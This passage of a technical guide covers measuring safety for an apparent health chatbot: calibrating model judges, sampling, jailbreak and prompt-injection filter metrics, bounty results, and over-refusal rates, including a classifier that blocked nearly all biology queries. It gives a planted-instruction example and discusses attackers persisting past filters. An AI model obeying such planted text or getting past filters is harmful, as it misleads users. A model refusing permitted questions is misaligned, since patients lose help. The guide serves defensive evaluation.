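Suppose the judge flags 3% of a sample, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The estimated rate of harmful conversations is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 conversations with 128 harmful ones, the judge catches about 103 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,872, or about 197. About two thirds of the 300 flags are therefore false, which is why the estimate is well below 3%.

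Rogan and Gladen proposed this adjustment in 1978, and it has long been used for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of these rates, intervals built on the judge's raw score hardly ever contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

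The correction can still fail, and for rare harms it often does. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in either figure cause large changes in the result. PolyGuard's figures in the Chinese study add up to only 0.75, so it flagged safe answers at a higher rate than unsafe ones. The estimate can also be negative, which happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, for example 1.5% against 2%.

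The most common problem is uncertainty about the judge's specificity. If it were 97% instead of 98%, the same 3% flag rate would imply no harm, and if it were 99%, it would imply a harm rate of 2.5%. Suppose the team measured specificity on 500 harmless conversations, of which the judge flagged 10, and sensitivity on 100 harmful ones, of which it caught 80. With 10,000 conversations in the main sample, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval for the harm rate from zero to about 2.8%.

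More than nine tenths of that uncertainty comes from the 500 harmless conversations, so running the judge on another million conversations would hardly reduce it. With 5,000 harmless conversations instead of 500, and 100 false alarms among them, the interval would narrow to between 0.6% and 2.0%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between harmless and harmful conversations. For this judge, the rule gives about ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas many teams would collect equal numbers.

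People must label some conversations to check the judge, and the paper discusses when it is better to estimate the rate from those labels alone. A calibrated judge has the greatest advantage when it is accurate and about half the cases are positive. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, none of the seven judges tested beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Stronger judges have appeared since, but rare events are a problem for them too. In the health team's example, labelling 600 random conversations would measure a true rate of 1.3% to within about 0.9 percentage points, while using the 600 labels to calibrate the judge would give a margin of about 1.7 points.

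The team can reuse a calibration in later weeks for as long as the judge's behaviour stays the same. They can also use the judge to choose which conversations to read, and for very rare harms this is probably its most valuable use.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) provides a checklist for reports that rely on model judges. Such a report should state whether the scores are raw or corrected, how large the calibration set was and which sources of randomness the interval covers. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals for both.

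Comparisons between two models need particular care because a judge may label one model's answers more accurately than the other's if their styles differ. Suppose that a new version of the assistant is as harmful as the old one but phrases its harmful answers more cautiously, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. With the old calibration, the corrected rate would drop from 1.3% to 0.95% even though the true rate had not changed. The checklist therefore requires a justification for using the same calibration for different models.

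### The rule of three

If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no harmful ones, the best single estimate of the rate of harmful conversations is zero, but they should not report the rate as zero. It is more useful to estimate how high the true rate could be without making that result surprising.

If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* independent conversations are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

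(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the rule of three. After 3,000 harmless conversations, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful conversations per million.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but conversations often are not. If 300 people wrote the 3,000 conversations, or if most of the conversations came from one afternoon, the sample contains less information than 3,000 independent conversations would, and the true bound is higher. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8 × *n*), which is 0.125% in this example.

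### A stratified sample

The team can use its judge's score for each conversation to improve on simple random sampling. *Stratified sampling* divides the traffic into groups, samples each group at its own rate and then scales each result to the size of its group. In this invented week, reviewers read 4,000 conversations from two groups.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Estimate for the group | Still possible (95%) |
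|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 60 | 22 to 130 |
| All others | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | up to 990 |

In the first group, which had the highest scores, reviewers found 6 harmful conversations out of 1,000, or 0.6%, which suggests 60 in the whole group. They found none in their sample of the second group, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%. The 990,000 conversations in that group could therefore include as many as 990 harmful ones, about sixteen times the estimate for the first group.

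We know the true count because the week is invented. It contains the 70 harmful conversations from the earlier examples, with 60 in the first group and 10 in the second. The estimate of 60 is therefore good, but the reviewers cannot know that. A sample of 3,000 from the second group's 990,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of including any of the 10 harmful ones. To bring the upper bound for that group down to 10, the reviewers would have to read about 297,000 of its conversations and find nothing harmful.

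Each group's result needs its own weight, because the reviewers read a tenth of the first group but only one in 330 of the second. Pooling the two groups is a common mistake. It gives a rate of 0.15% (six harmful conversations out of 4,000), or 1,500 a week, which is far too high.

Stratification also does less to lower the upper bound than people expect. If the team had read 4,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole week and found no harmful ones, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 750, lower than the stratified sample's 990. But the team would have had about a 76% chance of finding none, which would have left it with no examples to learn from. The stratified sample gives the team six real failures to investigate and a usable estimate for the traffic that its judge flags as risky. It provides little information about harms that the judge misses. A team that reads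 only flagged conversations learns nothing about those harms, and if an update makes the judge miss a whole class of harm, the team's figures will improve.

Since reading alone cannot settle the matter, the team needs other evidence about unflagged traffic. User reports are one source, and a second detector with different blind spots is another. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that when Anthropic had Claude assess its own conversations, the assessments revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. (The same paper's headline detection rate of 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so harms that both miss do not count against it.)

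The team can also write harmful test conversations and count how many the judge scores too low. This measures the judge's sensitivity to the harms the writers thought of. Batalis points out that, in biology, spotting errors planted in laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. Planted harmful conversations may likewise differ from real ones.

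### When the judge changes

A calibration applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of traffic it was measured on. If the judge runs on another company's model, an update to that model can make the assistant's measured harm rate jump even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Suppose an update lowers the judge's specificity from 98% to 96%, while the true rate stays at 1.3%. The judge now flags about 5% of conversations. A correction that still assumes 98% gives an estimated harm rate of 3.8%, about three times the true rate. An error that lowers the estimate is more dangerous, because people are less likely to investigate a fall in the harm rate.

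The team should keep the judge on one version where the supplier allows it, and keep a reference set of labelled conversations that it never uses to tune the judge. Before switching versions, it should run both on this set and examine the conversations they label differently. Suppose the new version flags 12 of the 500 harmless conversations that the old one passed, and passes 2 that the old one flagged. If the versions did not differ systematically, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. False alarms have risen from 10 to 20, so the team needs to recalibrate. It should also run both versions on live traffic for a few weeks to see how much of any sudden change in the chart comes from the switch.

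Calibration can also go out of date while the judge stays the same. The correction from Lee and colleagues still works when harm becomes more or less common, and they show that several rival methods do not. But it assumes that the judge is as likely to detect a harmful conversation in live traffic as in the calibration set. In the Chinese study, recall varied so much with the type of disguise that this assumption could easily fail. If acrostics or some other trick became popular among the assistant's users, the judge's average sensitivity would fall. A fixed reference set cannot reveal this, so reviewers should add newly labelled conversations from recent traffic every month and compare the judge's errors on the new cases with those on the old.

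### The privacy cost of reading

A team that reads 4,000 conversations a week reads 208,000 a year. Almost all of them come from people who did nothing wrong, and some will describe a pregnancy or an addiction they have told nobody else about. Under the rule of three, the team has to read twice as many harmless conversations to halve the upper bound for unflagged traffic. The certainty that some managers would like would require reading 297,000 conversations a week, which would amount to mass surveillance of patients.

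Removing names and contact details before review helps protect privacy, but a reviewer checking a dose needs the patient's age, weight and medicines, which may be enough to identify someone in a small town. The team can restrict access to a few trained reviewers, record who opens each conversation, and delete the text after an agreed period while keeping the label. However, nobody can relabel a deleted conversation if the rubric changes. Asking users for permission is fairer to them, but those who agree may have less sensitive questions than those who refuse, which would bias the estimate.

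Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using no user conversations. They wrote most of their queries themselves, screened them for personal information and let only designated reviewers inspect the harmful material. Such a set can be used to test a judge, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a harm occurs in real traffic. The health team can also use written cases to measure sensitivity, so that it does not have to search for rare real ones, and read patients' conversations only to estimate specificity and prevalence.

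## Input: detecting jailbreaks and planted instructions

The health assistant's first safeguard is its input filter, which has to catch plain forbidden requests and two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input the user writes to make a model do what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page, and its victim is usually the user. For example, someone might hide a line on a page about back pain that tells any chatbot reading it to recommend a certain supplement.

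### What the filter reads and returns

The simplest filter reads only the user's latest message. It can't catch a planted instruction, which arrives with a fetched page, and it may miss a request a user spreads over several messages. Filters on current products read more. According to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 along with everything the model reads, including memory, search results, files and content from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger them.

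A filter usually returns a score or a category of harm, and the team's rules determine the action. Anthropic sends some flagged requests, such as those for exploit code, to a less capable model and blocks others. A false alarm does less damage when the user gets a weaker answer than when they get none, so the health team should log the score, category and action separately.

The team also needs to know the filter's coverage, the share of traffic it checks. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If the health assistant's phone app carried a fifth of the traffic and bypassed the filter, a filter with 90% recall in tests would have about 72% recall in practice.

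### Five metrics for the input layer

| Metric | Definition | Source of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by harm type and language | Share of forbidden requests of that type and language that the filter flags | Written test cases, plus labelled live ones |
| False-positive rate on real traffic | Share of allowed conversations that the filter flags | A random sample of live conversations |
| Prompt-injection recall | Share of pages with planted instructions that the filter flags | Test pages, some with planted instructions |
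| Added delay | Response time with the filter, minus response time without it | Timings from the live product |
| Added cost | Computing cost of the filter as a share of the model's own | Billing or usage records |

A filter can have high overall recall and still miss most forbidden requests in one language. If it catches 1,760 of the 1,900 forbidden requests in English and 40 of the 100 in Spanish, its overall recall is 90%, but its recall is 93% in English and 40% in Spanish.

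Prompt-injection recall is calculated over pages rather than requests. The test pages should include harmless ones that resemble an attack. Medicine leaflets, for example, often contain commands such as "stop taking this and call a doctor", and a filter that treats every command as a planted instruction would remove pages the assistant needs.

Average delay is a poor guide. If a quick check takes 20 milliseconds and one conversation in twenty then gets a second check that takes two seconds, the average delay is only 120 milliseconds, but tens of thousands of people a week wait more than two seconds. The team should also report the delay for the slowest 5% of conversations.

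### The base-rate problem

With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the hypothetical filter flags 11,780 conversations a week, and only 15% of those flags are correct. Catching all 2,000 forbidden requests would bring the total to 11,980 flags and raise the correct share only to 17%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more, as this table shows for a filter with 90% recall.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a week | All flags | Precision |
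|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,800 | 101,600 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,980 | 11,780 | 15.3% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 2,798 | 64.3% |
| 0.05% | 499 | 2,299 | 78.3% |

In practice, making a filter less sensitive also costs some recall, so the choice of cut-off score is a decision of its own.

Planted instructions are likely to be rarer than forbidden requests, which lowers precision further. Suppose 50 conversations a week involve a page with planted instructions. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag 45 of them and about 1,000 others, for a precision of 4%. That may be acceptable if the assistant only drops the suspicious page and uses another source, but it would be much harder to justify if the assistant ended the conversation.

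A team can lower the false-positive rate by running two filters in sequence and acting only when both flag a conversation. Suppose the first catches 95% of forbidden requests and flags 5% of allowed ones. Of the requests passed to it, the second catches 95% of the forbidden ones and flags 2% of the allowed ones. Together they have a recall of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and a false-positive rate of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. The team has to measure the second filter on conversations that the first one flagged, because these are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

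### Detecting an attack and preventing a harmful answer

A filter that flags a request may not have prevented a harmful answer, because the model might have refused anyway. Missed requests also don't always lead to harmful answers. In the invented week, 70 of the 200 forbidden requests that pass the filter do.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study of jailbreak filters, uses two measures of security. The *pass guardrail rate* is the share of attacks that a filter lets through, which for an input filter is one minus its recall on attacks. The *attack success rate* is the share that get past both the filter and the model. The framework also covers efficiency, measured by added delay and GPU memory, and utility, measured by the false-positive rate.

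They tested nine filters, some in more than one version, against nine kinds of attack. The tests included 1,000 jailbreak prompts found in the wild, 315 prompts in Bengali and two kinds of attack that use several messages. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. The table shows results for four of the input filters protecting Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The first two columns of figures are averages over the nine kinds of attack.

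| Input filter | Attacks let through | Attacks that succeeded | Bengali attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% | 34.9% |

Llama Guard stopped almost 30% of the attacks, yet the success rate fell by only one percentage point. This suggests the model would have resisted most of what the filter caught. In Bengali, Prompt Guard caught nothing, but only 4.4% of the attacks succeeded, the same as with no filter. A team that looked only at the success rate would not notice that its filter did not work in Bengali until it switched to a model that complied with such requests more readily.

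The pass rates of input filters and output filters are not comparable. For the three filters that Wang and colleagues also tested on answers, the pass rate and the success rate are identical, apparently because only an undetected harmful answer counts as a pass. The model's refusals therefore lower an output filter's pass rate but not an input filter's.

The health team can measure how many harmful answers its input filter prevents. It runs a sample of the blocked requests through the model offline, with the filter off, and counts the harmful answers. If 100 of the 1,800 blocked requests would have produced a harmful answer, the filter prevents 100 a week.

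False alarm rates varied widely. One version of the SelfDefend filter flagged 22.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. On 805 ordinary instructions, Gradient Cuff had the highest rate, 8.3%. At that rate, the health assistant would stop about 83,000 allowed conversations a week. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts that look harmful when it read only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also read the answer.

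Most of the filters added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, gave the best protection but was among the slowest and used the most memory. An input filter can save time when it blocks an attack, because the request never reaches the model, whereas an output filter has to wait for the model's answer.

Wang and colleagues also combine five equally weighted measures into one score, and Prompt Guard ranks first. It is small and fast, but it let through 94% of attacks of two kinds and all attacks in Bengali, so a public health service would probably not choose it.

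The study also tested prompt injection on 203 samples. The planted instructions did not stop the filters from running their safety checks, but the filters' ability to detect the instructions was modest at best. Good recall on jailbreaks is therefore not evidence of good recall on prompt injections. The filters protected Llama 3 and Vicuna, which are several generations old, so the ranking may not hold today.

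### When the filter also reads retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the assistant adds a database page to a question before the model answers. A filter that reads the combined text has to judge the page as well as the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents can change a filter's verdict.

Researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as filters. Each filter judged every query twice, first alone and then with five relevant Wikipedia passages. The *flip rate*, the share of queries on which the verdict changed, averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%.

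On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with a flip rate of 24%, and about nine in ten of its changes were for the worse. Because every query was harmful, this means that with a few encyclopedia passages in its input, the filter newly missed about 21.6% of the queries and newly caught about 2.4%, so its recall fell by about 19 percentage points.

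A single passage caused much of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Random passages disturbed two of the filters more than relevant ones did, so relevance was not the main cause. Giving the filters more time to reason helped only slightly, as did telling them about the added documents.

The flip rate requires no labels. The health team can run its filter on live questions with and without the database page and count how often the filter's decision changes, without anyone reading the conversations. The team needs labels only to learn which changes were for the worse. The study's documents contained no planted instructions, so its flip rate measures stability, not resistance to prompt injection.

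Checking the user's message and the fetched page separately would keep stray context from affecting the verdict on the message, but the filter would miss any attack that is visible only when it reads the two together. Whichever design the team picks, it should test the filter on text in exactly the form it will receive in the live product.

### Figures from deployed filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for filters in use. Its constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a model generates from a written set of rules, the "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the same classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

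*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation checked inputs and outputs separately, which some attacks exploited. The new classifier reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. This design doesn't fit neatly into the input or output layer, so a product team that uses it should record whether each block came before or after the answer began, and count each block once.

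To save money, the researchers put a cheap first stage in front of an accurate second one. The cost per conversation is

cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage.

In an intermediate version, the first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Checking a conversation therefore took, on average, 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation of a second-stage check. The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, a very simple classifier that reuses calculations the protected model has already made. The probe adds almost no computation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure. Anthropic puts the added computation at around 1% for one of its larger models.

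Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. They call this a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system gives verdicts without acting on them. The final version flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% published for the first generation, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new design therefore accounts for a small part of the fall.

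The figure is also a flag rate, not a false-positive rate. It includes any correct flags, so it gives only an upper limit on false alarms, and calculating precision would require labelling the flagged queries. It isn't a sensible target for other products either. If the health assistant's filter flagged only 0.05% of conversations, it would flag 500 a week and could catch at most a quarter of the 2,000 forbidden requests.

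A classifier's average flag rate can be low even when its rate in one subject is very high. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions refused. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results were affected too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the 85% figure measures only switches, so it doesn't establish whether recall changed. Nearly all of a health assistant's traffic falls in the affected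 subject, so a supplier's overall flag rate would be of little use.

Some of these false alarms are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. The health team could do the same with questions about dangerous doses, but it should count these planned blocks separately from mistakes, because retraining can fix mistakes but only a change of policy can remove planned blocks.

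### Why recall on known attacks is too high

Teams often measure recall on a fixed collection of known attacks. Recall rises over time as developers train their filters on that collection or similar material, while attackers stop using methods that no longer work. The test still measures how well the filter stops old attacks, but it overstates recall against attackers who adapt.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) compares how well new classifiers block known jailbreak methods and successful attacks from a bounty programme, which pays outsiders to break a system. Anthropic applied the known methods to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They blocked 98.3% of the bounty attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system. The new classifiers therefore missed 1.7% of the bounty attacks,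 nearly six times the 0.3% they missed with the known methods. The 98.3% figure probably overstates the protection, because the participants had been attacking an early version and had not yet had a chance to adapt to the new one.

Attackers can get past a filter through persistence as well as skill. If a filter catches each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − *r*ᵏ. With 90% recall, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success. With 99.7% recall, a hundred attempts still give a 26% chance. The formula only illustrates the scale of the problem, because real attempts are not independent. Some requests never get through, and people learn from their failures. But someone who needs ten attempts will probably trigger several flags, so the health team should also measure recall per user, which is the share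 of users making forbidden requests whom the filter flags at least once.

More realistic tests use attacks that were held out of the filter's training. For example, a team can train the filter on earlier attacks and test it on later ones. Anthropic did this with about 16,000 prompts from outside testers. After it trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the first half, the attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that the classifier did more than memorize old prompts. But the people who wrote the second half had never faced the retrained classifier, so the test doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

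A stricter test leaves out a whole family of attacks, for example all those that rely on role-play, and then measures recall on that family alone. The hardest test uses fresh attacks that a red team, a group hired to break the product, writes against the current filter. Invented results for the health assistant might look like this:

| Test set | Cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks used in training | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
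| New attacks from known families | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| A family left out of training | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| This month's red-team attacks | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The last figure depends on which attempts the team counts. If the testers submit only the attacks that worked, recall is zero by definition, so they must also record the attacks that failed. Once the team trains the filter on this month's attacks, those attacks belong in the first row, and next month's test needs new ones.

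Bounties measure how much effort it takes to break the filter. Anthropic's programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a domain. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. A lack of reports is reassuring only if skilled people are trying, so Anthropic also planned to track how many testers were active.

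Successful attacks are rare in such programmes, which makes comparisons uncertain. Testers of Cunningham and colleagues' final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, a large apparent improvement. But at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

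Jailbreaks reported through a bounty also need to be graded by severity. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it requires, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic wrote them for cyberattacks, but the health team could use them to decide whether a new jailbreak needs a fix the same day.

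Every fix can create false alarms. Anthropic's retrained Fable 5 classifier blocked one reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. In the 2025 test with the split by date, the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The health team should rerun its false-positive test on ordinary patients' questions each time it updates the filter to catch a new attack.

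## Model behaviour: whether it refuses and complies when it should

Some forbidden requests will get past any input filter, and the model has to refuse them. It also has to help the far larger number of people whose requests the policy allows. *Refusal appropriateness* measures how often the model refuses what it should refuse, answers what it should answer, and does each well. The team should measure it with the filters off, because otherwise a blocked request would look like a refusal by the model.

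Suppose the health team runs 500 forbidden and 500 allowed prompts through the model, with these invented results.

| | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 460 | 35 |
| Model answers | 40 | 465 |

The model refuses 92% of the forbidden prompts, and its over-refusal rate is 7%. A model that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would refuse all 500 forbidden prompts, so a team that tested only those would give it a perfect score and rank it above the real model. But it would also refuse all 500 allowed prompts. On live traffic, it would prevent every harmful answer but give no help in 998,000 conversations a week, including those with people who have chest pain.

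### The quality of the response

The table counts all refusals as equal, but some are more useful than others. When a user who wants to die asks how many tablets would be fatal, the model can refuse in one sentence and stop, or it can explain that it won't give a quantity, offer a crisis line number and ask whether the person is safe right now. Answers also vary in usefulness. A parent who asks at two in the morning for a child's maximum dose gets little help from a reply that doses depend on weight and a pharmacist can advise.

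Reviewers can therefore grade each response on how much of the permitted help it gives, whether it offers a safe alternative to what it withholds, and whether it clearly explains what it will not do. Suppose that 322 of the 460 correct refusals and 400 of the 465 correct answers meet the team's standard. The share of forbidden prompts that the model handles well then falls from 92% to 64%, and the share of allowed prompts falls from 93% to 80%.

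Partial help is sometimes the best response. If a student asks how paracetamol damages the liver, the model can explain the mechanism without giving a toxic dose. But a model may also say it is refusing and then give the dangerous detail, and reviewers should count that response as an answer. The policy's examples need to show how much of a borderline request the model may answer, or two reviewers will classify the same response differently.

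### Matched prompts

If all the forbidden prompts concern overdoses and all the allowed ones concern hay fever, a model can score well by refusing every prompt that contains the word "overdose". Matched prompts remove this shortcut. They come in pairs on the same subject and in similar words, and the policy forbids only one prompt in each pair.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency. Asking a model to summarise public reports of a chemical plant accident is ordinary work, but asking it for ways to cause such an accident, presented as a training exercise, is not. The company's FORTRESS benchmark contains 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them.

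The health team can write its own pairs by starting with a forbidden prompt and changing only the fact that makes it forbidden. For example, "How many of these tablets would it take to kill me?" might become "How many of these tablets can I take in a day?" The medicine, length, tone and spelling mistakes should stay the same, since the model could otherwise react to changes in those. Two reviewers then apply the policy to the prompts in random order. If they can't agree on which prompt is forbidden, the pair is unsuitable for scoring the model, though it may reveal a gap in the policy.

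Scoring the pairs together shows more than two separate rates. Here are invented results for 200 pairs.

| | Answers the harmless prompt | Refuses the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the harmful prompt | 150 | 30 |
| Answers the harmful prompt | 16 | 4 |

The model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 17% of the harmless ones, and it handles both prompts correctly in 75% of pairs. In the 30 pairs where it refuses both prompts, it is probably reacting to the subject. In the 16 where it answers both, it has failed to detect the harmful one. The four pairs it gets backwards are worth reading individually, because the labels may be wrong. A model that refuses everything gets no pairs right, and one that refuses half of all prompts at random gets 25%.

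Pairs also help show whether training has improved a model's judgment or just made it more cautious. When Scale AI trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the first stage cut its risk score on FORTRESS from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages cut the score to 15.3 but raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%, so some of the later improvement may come from greater caution.

The company's profiling test gave a clearer result. It contains 260 requests to score or sort people by guessed traits such as religion, each paired with a lawful version that leaves out the profiling. Training another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, raised its refusal rate on the profiling requests from 8% to 59%, while it completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after. The trained model also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas that its training data did not cover, tenant screening and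 enforcement. Bolt had learned to distinguish the two kinds of request, although it still complied with about four in ten of the profiling requests.

Over-refusal is much higher on matched prompts than on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts are deliberately written to resemble forbidden ones. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's one million allowed conversations a week resemble forbidden ones, and that the model refuses 17% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then refuses about 3,400 + 1,000 = 4,400 allowed conversations a week, or 0.44%. The team needs the 17% rate to improve the model and the 0.44% rate to estimate how many people are wrongly refused help.

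Paired prompts become less useful once models learn to handle a public set, as they eventually do. XSTest, for example, has 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe look-alikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. Some requests also have no matching pair, because a worried parent and a person at risk may type the same words. Without more context, a model can't tell them apart, so the team should ask for one reply that is safe for both, such as the maximum daily dose with a warning and an emergency number.

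### Why keyword matching miscounts refusals

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "can't" or "I'm sorry", but this also counts some helpful answers. In a health assistant, "I'm sorry to hear your son is ill" often begins a helpful answer, and "you can't take these two medicines together" may be what the user needed to know.

In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers by keyword and with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. The table covers two of their sets of harmful prompts and the answers from DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small reasoning model with no added defence.

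| Prompts | Answers with a refusal keyword | Safe according to Llama Guard 3 | Safe according to Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful half | 33.5% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| AdvBench | 65.6% | 51.9% | 63.1% |

On XSTest, Llama Guard 3 classified at least 41.5% of the answers (75.0 − 33.5) as safe even though they contained no refusal keyword. A model can answer safely without refusing, for example by asking whether the user is in danger and giving a helpline number, or by discussing the subject without the harmful part. On AdvBench, keyword matching made the opposite error. At least 13.7% of the answers contained a refusal keyword but were unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, which can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

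The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Kim and colleagues added a defence called SafeInfer to the same model, the share of safe answers on XSTest rose to 82.5% as measured by Llama Guard 3 but fell to 62.5% as measured by Llama Guard 4. The keyword rate fell to 22.5%. Neither judge's result is conclusive, since Llama Guard 4 missed more than half of the unsafe answers to disguised queries in the Chinese study of judges. The health team should therefore also calibrate its judge for refusals, using responses that people have labelled as refusals, answers or something in between.

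### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA. The firm wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used against them.

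To merge the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones into a single score, Artificial Analysis uses a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more influence because the harms are so serious. With an arithmetic mean, such a score would be

score = *w* × refusal rate + (1 − *w*) × compliance rate, where *w* is above 0.5.

With an illustrative weight of 0.6 on refusing harmful requests, a model that refuses everything scores 60, and one that answers everything scores 40. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 93, as does a model that refuses 99% and answers 84%. But the first lets through five times as many harmful requests, and the second turns away 60% more harmless ones. The right choice between them would differ for a public health service and a tool for professional toxicologists, so the health team should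 look at the two rates before the score.

If the team wants its own score to give no credit for refusing everything, it can use a weighted harmonic mean, 1 / (*w* / refusal rate + (1 − *w*) / compliance rate), which falls to zero when either rate does. Choosing *w* still requires the team to judge how many patients it would leave unanswered to prevent one harmful answer.

The index does not yet cover some risk areas, such as privacy and bias, and its two rates do not measure the quality of a response. A curt refusal counts the same as one that directs a suicidal user to help. Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because the firm tests open models without filters, while a closed model's score may include refusals by its maker's own filter.

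### MedHarm, a benchmark of dangerous medical questions

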